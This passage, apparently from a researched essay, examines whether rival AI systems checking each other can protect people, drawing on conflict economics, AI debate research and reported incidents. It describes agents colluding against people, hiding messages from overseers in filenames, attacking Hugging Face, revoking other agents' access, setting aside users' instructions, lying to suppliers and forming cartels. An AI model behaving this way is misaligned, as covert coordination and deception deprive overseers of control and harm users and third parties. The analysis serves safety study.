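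Under this arrangement the systems would still check one another, but Bayesian Investor points out that to humans they might look like an unchecked government with little need for its citizens. The coding agents that settled their differences with a tournament did something similar on a tiny scale when they set aside two users' instructions. Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined* similarly concludes that a balance of power can stop one company or government from dominating the rest but offers little protection if the AI systems coordinate against people.

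Drexler replies that this picture depends on agents having lasting goals, memories and freedom to talk, and that developers can build systems without these features. Bayesian Investor doubts the deal would be so neat, because an AI system's values may not fit into an explicit formula, and a system that reads another's code can't be certain that the other is actually running that code.

I think Drexler's reply is better than the one based on uncertainty about code. That uncertainty makes an agreement less likely, but systems that can't agree may fight, and people would have to live through the fight. Drexler's approach would remove the conditions for both outcomes. But companies may not prevent collusion even if they can, because memory and communication make agents more useful, and Anderson expects AI companies to train agents to work together on increasingly large tasks.

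### Losing ground without an attack

People could also be harmed without any AI system deciding to harm them. In 2021, Andrew Critch, a mathematician who works on AI safety, described one way this could happen. Companies hand their management to AI because it makes decisions faster, and these automated firms increasingly trade with one another. Any firm that slows down so that people can follow its decisions loses business. Eventually the automated economy uses up resources that people need to live.

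In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom considers a world with many competing AI systems. Digital workers can be copied cheaply, so competition pushes wages down towards the cost of running one, which may be far below what a person needs to live on. Bostrom compares people to horses, whose numbers in the United States fell from about 26 million in 1915 to about 2 million by the early 1950s, after machines took over their work.

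Unlike horses, which owned nothing, people own the companies. Suppose people start with 90% of all wealth and spend some of the income from it, so their wealth grows by 5% a year. Automated firms control the rest and reinvest all their income, so their wealth grows by 10% a year. After a century, people's share has fallen to about 8%, but they are about 130 times richer. The falling share could still hurt them, even as they get richer, if they have to bid against the firms for land and energy or if political power follows wealth.

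A second reply is that AI systems that really serve their principals would warn them and help them agree on rules. That may be right, but such rules bind only if someone enforces them. Mutual checking can't enforce them, because no firm in Critch's sequence attacks another, and rivalry between systems with different goals drives the process. Yudkowsky worries that the systems will cooperate too well, while Critch worries that they will compete too hard. For a balance among the systems to protect people, they would have to refuse deals against people and accept limits on their competition, and having different goals doesn't by itself make them do either.

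### When rivals can coexist without a ruler

Rivals with no authority above them may not stay in balance. Hirshleifer (1995), in *Anarchy and Its Breakdown*, modelled contestants who divide their effort between producing things and fighting over resources. He found that such an arrangement can last only if fighting is not too decisive and each contestant's income stays above the minimum it needs to survive. He applied the idea to international struggles, Prohibition-era gangs, gold miners and male elephant seals.

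The hospital and insurer could stay in balance at a fairly high decisiveness because winning one dispute didn't make either stronger in the next. In Hirshleifer's setting, resources won today pay for tomorrow's fighting. If two rivals hold $R_1$ and $R_2$ and spend the same share on fighting, the ratio of their holdings after the next round is

$$\frac{R_1'}{R_2'} = \left(\frac{R_1}{R_2}\right)^r,$$

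where $r$ is decisiveness. Suppose they start with 51 and 49 out of 100. When $r = 0.5$, the leader has 50.5 after one round and the gap keeps shrinking. When $r = 2$, the leader has 52, then 54, then 58, and after seven rounds it has more than 99. The balance is dynamically stable only when $r$ is below 1.

Rivals in a stable balance can still spend much of their resources on fighting. If each rival chooses the level of fighting that maximizes its lasting income, and every unit spent on production yields one unit of income, both spend a share $r/(2-r)$ of their resources on fighting.

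| Decisiveness | Share spent on fighting | Income of each rival, from 100 units in total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33% | 33 |
| 0.75 | 60% | 20 |
| 0.9 | 82% | 9 |

If each rival needs an income of 15 to survive, coexistence fails at 0.9 even though neither side can overwhelm the other. According to Hirshleifer, anarchy then gives way to either a formless scramble for resources or a more organised system such as a hierarchy. The hierarchy might be a government that keeps the peace or one AI system in charge of everything.

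With people as a third party, and all three still spending the same share on fighting, people can end up with little even if the two AI systems are perfectly balanced. If a unit of human effort is a tenth as effective as a unit of AI effort, people get about 5% of the resources when $r = 0.5$ and 0.05% when $r = 0.75$. If it is a hundredth as effective, they get about 0.5% even when $r = 0.5$.

Conflict between AI systems on a single server can be extremely decisive, as when one coding agent revoked the others' access. Conflict across thousands of separately run networks should be less decisive, because capturing one network doesn't give control of the rest. But if most of the networks run the same software, a single flaw could expose many of them at once. Using different software across networks may therefore matter as much as having AI systems with different goals.

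*A Typology of Military Conflict Based on the Hirshleifer Contest* (Ewerhart, 2021) analyses a related model in which victory depends on the difference between the two sides' resources. The model has a single equilibrium, which can be peace, submission, insurgency or war. Advances in weaponry are an important cause of conflict in this model, and less often resolve it.

### What rivals could agree to instead of fighting

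The rivals in Hirshleifer's model never negotiate. The political scientist James Fearon asked in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) why states that can negotiate ever fight, given that fighting destroys things both sides value.

Suppose two sides dispute a prize worth 1. Side A would win a fight with probability $p$, and fighting would cost the sides $c_A$ and $c_B$. A expects $p - c_A$ from fighting and B expects $1 - p - c_B$. Both therefore prefer any division that gives A a share $x$ with

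$$p - c_A < x < p + c_B.$$

If A has a 60% chance of winning and fighting would use up resources worth 10% of the prize on each side, any division that gives A between 50% and 70% is better for both than fighting. The range exists because fighting is wasteful, and it gets wider as the waste increases.

The same formula makes Yudkowsky's worry somewhat more precise. If people were in A's place, with no chance of winning, and the AI systems would lose 2% of the prize by defeating them, the AI systems would concede at most 2%. When all parties care only about themselves, people can get no more than the AI systems would lose by defeating them. People could do much better if some of the AI systems valued human welfare, but the protection would then come from those systems' goals, and the balance of power would matter only in keeping those systems from losing.

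Some prizes seem impossible to divide, like the backend that could run in only one language. Fearon notes that the sides can often pay compensation or draw lots, as mafia families reportedly did to allocate construction contracts. Powell (2006) argues that indivisibility is really a commitment problem. Both sides would do better by drawing lots than by fighting, but the loser has to honour the result.

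Fearon gives two main reasons why sides might fight even if a good deal always exists. One is that they have hidden information and a motive to mislead each other about it. If fighting would lose each side 10% of what is at stake, no division is acceptable to both once their estimates of their own chances add up to more than 120%, for example if both expect to win with probability 65%. Before Russia and Japan went to war in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while Japan's chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty if his side attacked at once. Japan couldn't correct the Russians just by announcing that its army was good, and explaining how it planned to win would have made winning harder.

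AI systems that could prove what code they run might avoid this problem, if the code revealed their strength and intentions. But today's agents bluff. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, made up prices to pressure its suppliers. A rival that expects bluffs has no reason to believe an honest statement of strength.

Fearon's other reason is that one side may be unable to promise that it will keep the deal. This can happen when attacking first is a big advantage. Suppose A wins 72% of the time if it strikes first and 48% if B does. A then needs at least 62% to refrain from attacking, but B will accept A having at most 58%, so no deal satisfies both. Repeated dealings don't help when one surprise attack permanently removes the loser's ability to respond. The threat of retaliation could therefore restrain Ana's and Ben's assistants, but not agents that can lock each other out. Fearon doubts that first-strike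 advantages have often been large enough to cause wars by themselves, and thinks they mainly shrink the range of possible deals. But military history may be a poor guide to AI systems, because one program can revoke another's password faster than any army has been able to disable its enemy.

An expected shift in power creates a similar problem. Suppose B would win a fight today with probability 60%, but next period the odds will reverse permanently. The prize is worth 100 over all periods, including 10 for the current one. If fighting costs each side 10% of whatever remains of the prize, B can expect 50 by fighting now. If B waits, A can offer it the entire current period, worth 10, but afterwards A will leave B with only 30% of the remaining 90, which is 27. B therefore gets at most 37 by waiting, so it attacks. A permanent split of 55 to 45 in B's favour would be better for both, but A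 can't commit to keeping that split once it is stronger.

Speed matters in this calculation. If the shift took long enough that half the prize's value came first, A could offer B 50 now and 15 later, and B would wait. Fearon's general condition for an attack is

$$\delta p_2 - p_1 > c_B(1-\delta)^2,$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the rising side's chances of winning before and after the shift, $\delta$ is the value of the next period relative to this one, and $c_B$ is the declining side's cost measured against one period's prize. When power moves quickly, the rising side has only a short time in which to buy the other off. Balance-of-power diplomacy had a partial remedy, which was for the state that gained territory to let its rivals gain some too. AI developers could in principle do something similar by sharing computing power or access to their models.

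### How fast the lead changes among AI developers

Epoch AI, a research institute, combines the results of many tests into one index of language models' capability. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023. The next-longest lead, held by the company's o1, lasted a little over three months. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead has changed 17 times since February 2024, and a model typically holds it for about seven weeks.

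Many of these changes are between models from the same company. The lead in Epoch AI's scores passed from GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 Pro, GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4 Pro and, in April 2026, GPT-5.5 Pro. Only two of those six changes moved the lead to a different company, from OpenAI to Google and back. Some leads are also too small to mean much. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.3 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released in June, scored 161.0, with a margin of error of several points on each. Artificial Analysis (2026), using a different index, put Claude Fable 5.1 ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September.

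Epoch AI finds that every leading model since 2023 has been American. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

The lead among American AI companies changes often, which gives some support to the case for mutual restraint. A developer that leads for seven weeks has little time to turn its advantage into control, and its rivals' models are nearly as capable. If companies expect to keep overtaking one another, none faces the permanent decline that makes an attack worthwhile in Fearon's model. This could change if one company's AI began improving itself faster than rivals could follow, because the others would then expect to fall behind permanently.

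An index ranking is only a rough measure of power, however. It leaves out how many copies of a model a company can run, what those copies can access, and any models the company keeps to itself, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview.

### Incidents in which agents joined in

Anderson reviews three incidents in which AI agents worked together on something harmful. In the largest, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents had compromised OpenAI's internal package manager, a system for distributing software, and communicated by putting messages in filenames there. Agents used attack methods that others had posted, and one gave its peers' participation as a reason to continue. OpenAI once cleared this message board without noticing what it was, and the agents eventually set it up again.

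An agent that disagreed with the attack could have reported it. Anderson knows of no evidence that any did, or that any tried to stop the others. But he points out that an agent would probably have found the board only if it was already looking for a way to cheat, so the agents that saw the messages were the least likely to object. OpenAI had also switched off its monitoring for these tests and used models with weakened refusals.

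The second incident is the UK AI Security Institute's test in which Mythos 5 attacked a real software project. Copies of the model coordinated across separate runs through public code repositories, and some used accounts that other copies had created. In the third, which Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, a hacking group divided a spying campaign into harmless-looking tasks and gave them to different Claude agents. The hackers planned that collaboration, and the agents couldn't see the whole campaign. The incident still shows a limit of mutual checking, because an agent can't object to a crime when it sees only one harmless-looking part.

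The agents in each incident came from a single developer, so the incidents do not test Drexler's claim that sufficiently different systems would fail to collude. These agents are more like the ten critics who are copies of one another. Evidence on mixed groups is thin and comes from simulated markets, where combining models from different companies did not reliably prevent collusion. Those agents could all profit by keeping prices high, whereas Drexler's critics would gain more by exposing one another. Anderson also favours diversity and recommends that monitors be different models from the agents they watch, ideally from a different family.

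Training agents to resist one another has also had side effects. Anthropic trained Claude to resist manipulation by hostile agents and to run businesses, and linked this training to the lies and illegal cartels in the vending-machine simulations. Anderson reports that the behaviour disappeared when Anthropic trained Opus 4.8 without it, though Andon Labs still saw that model join some cartels.

### Debate as a deliberate version

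Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a small, controlled form of mutual checking in *AI Safety via Debate* (2018). Two AI systems argue for opposite answers to a question, and a human judge, who may know much less than either, picks the winner. The game is zero-sum, so neither system gains by covering for the other.

Suppose two debaters disagree about the total of 1,024 receipts, and the judge has time to read only one. The dishonest debater claims $50,000 when the true total is $40,000. The honest debater asks for the totals of the two halves. If these add up to $50,000, at least one must be false, and the honest debater picks a false one and asks for the totals of its halves. After ten rounds they are arguing about a single receipt, which the judge reads. A capable honest debater always wins this game, so lying is a losing strategy and honesty is an equilibrium.

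Irving and colleagues proved a general version for ideal debaters. With a single adviser, a judge who can check only short arguments can settle questions whose answers have a short proof. With two opposed debaters, the same judge can settle what computer scientists believe is a much larger class of questions, including some whose full written proofs would be astronomically long. The theorem assumes perfect play, and the Go programs show that training against an opponent can stop well short of that.

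In experiments, debate helps most when the debaters can see evidence that the judge can't. Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) had language models debate questions about stories the judges had not read, with a tool that confirmed which quotations were real. Human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% without a debate, and weaker language models improved as judges from 48% to 76%. Judges became more accurate when the researchers made the debaters more persuasive without retraining them, for example by generating several versions of an argument and keeping the one that a model rated most convincing. This suggests that the true answer was easier to defend.

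Zachary Kenton and colleagues (2024) tested debate on a wider range of tasks, again with weaker models as judges. Debate worked better than having a single adviser argue for an answer that might be wrong. It also worked better than letting the judge answer alone when the debaters had a text the judge lacked, but on mathematics, coding and logic the results of that comparison were mixed. This is discouraging because people will most need help with questions where AI systems reason better than they do, not where the systems merely have more information. Both studies also used models that are now far behind the best.

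Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described a deeper problem in 2020, which they call obfuscated arguments. The receipts are an easy case because the honest debater can always tell which half is wrong. But a dishonest debater can present a thousand-step argument with an error that neither side can find, even if the honest debater knows that the conclusion is false. If the honest debater challenges one step at random, it has a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding the mistake, and the argument looks sound to the judge.

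In 2025, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a remedy in which one debater breaks its claim into smaller claims and the other estimates how likely each is to be true. The second debater can then express doubt without finding the exact error. They prove that an honest debater can win this way without vastly more computing power than a dishonest one, provided the argument doesn't depend on tiny changes in those probabilities, a condition many real arguments may not meet.

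The rules also depend on both debaters trying to win. If two copies of one model share an aim outside the debate, each might lose rather than expose the other. The judge would have little reason to suspect this, since every debate has a loser.
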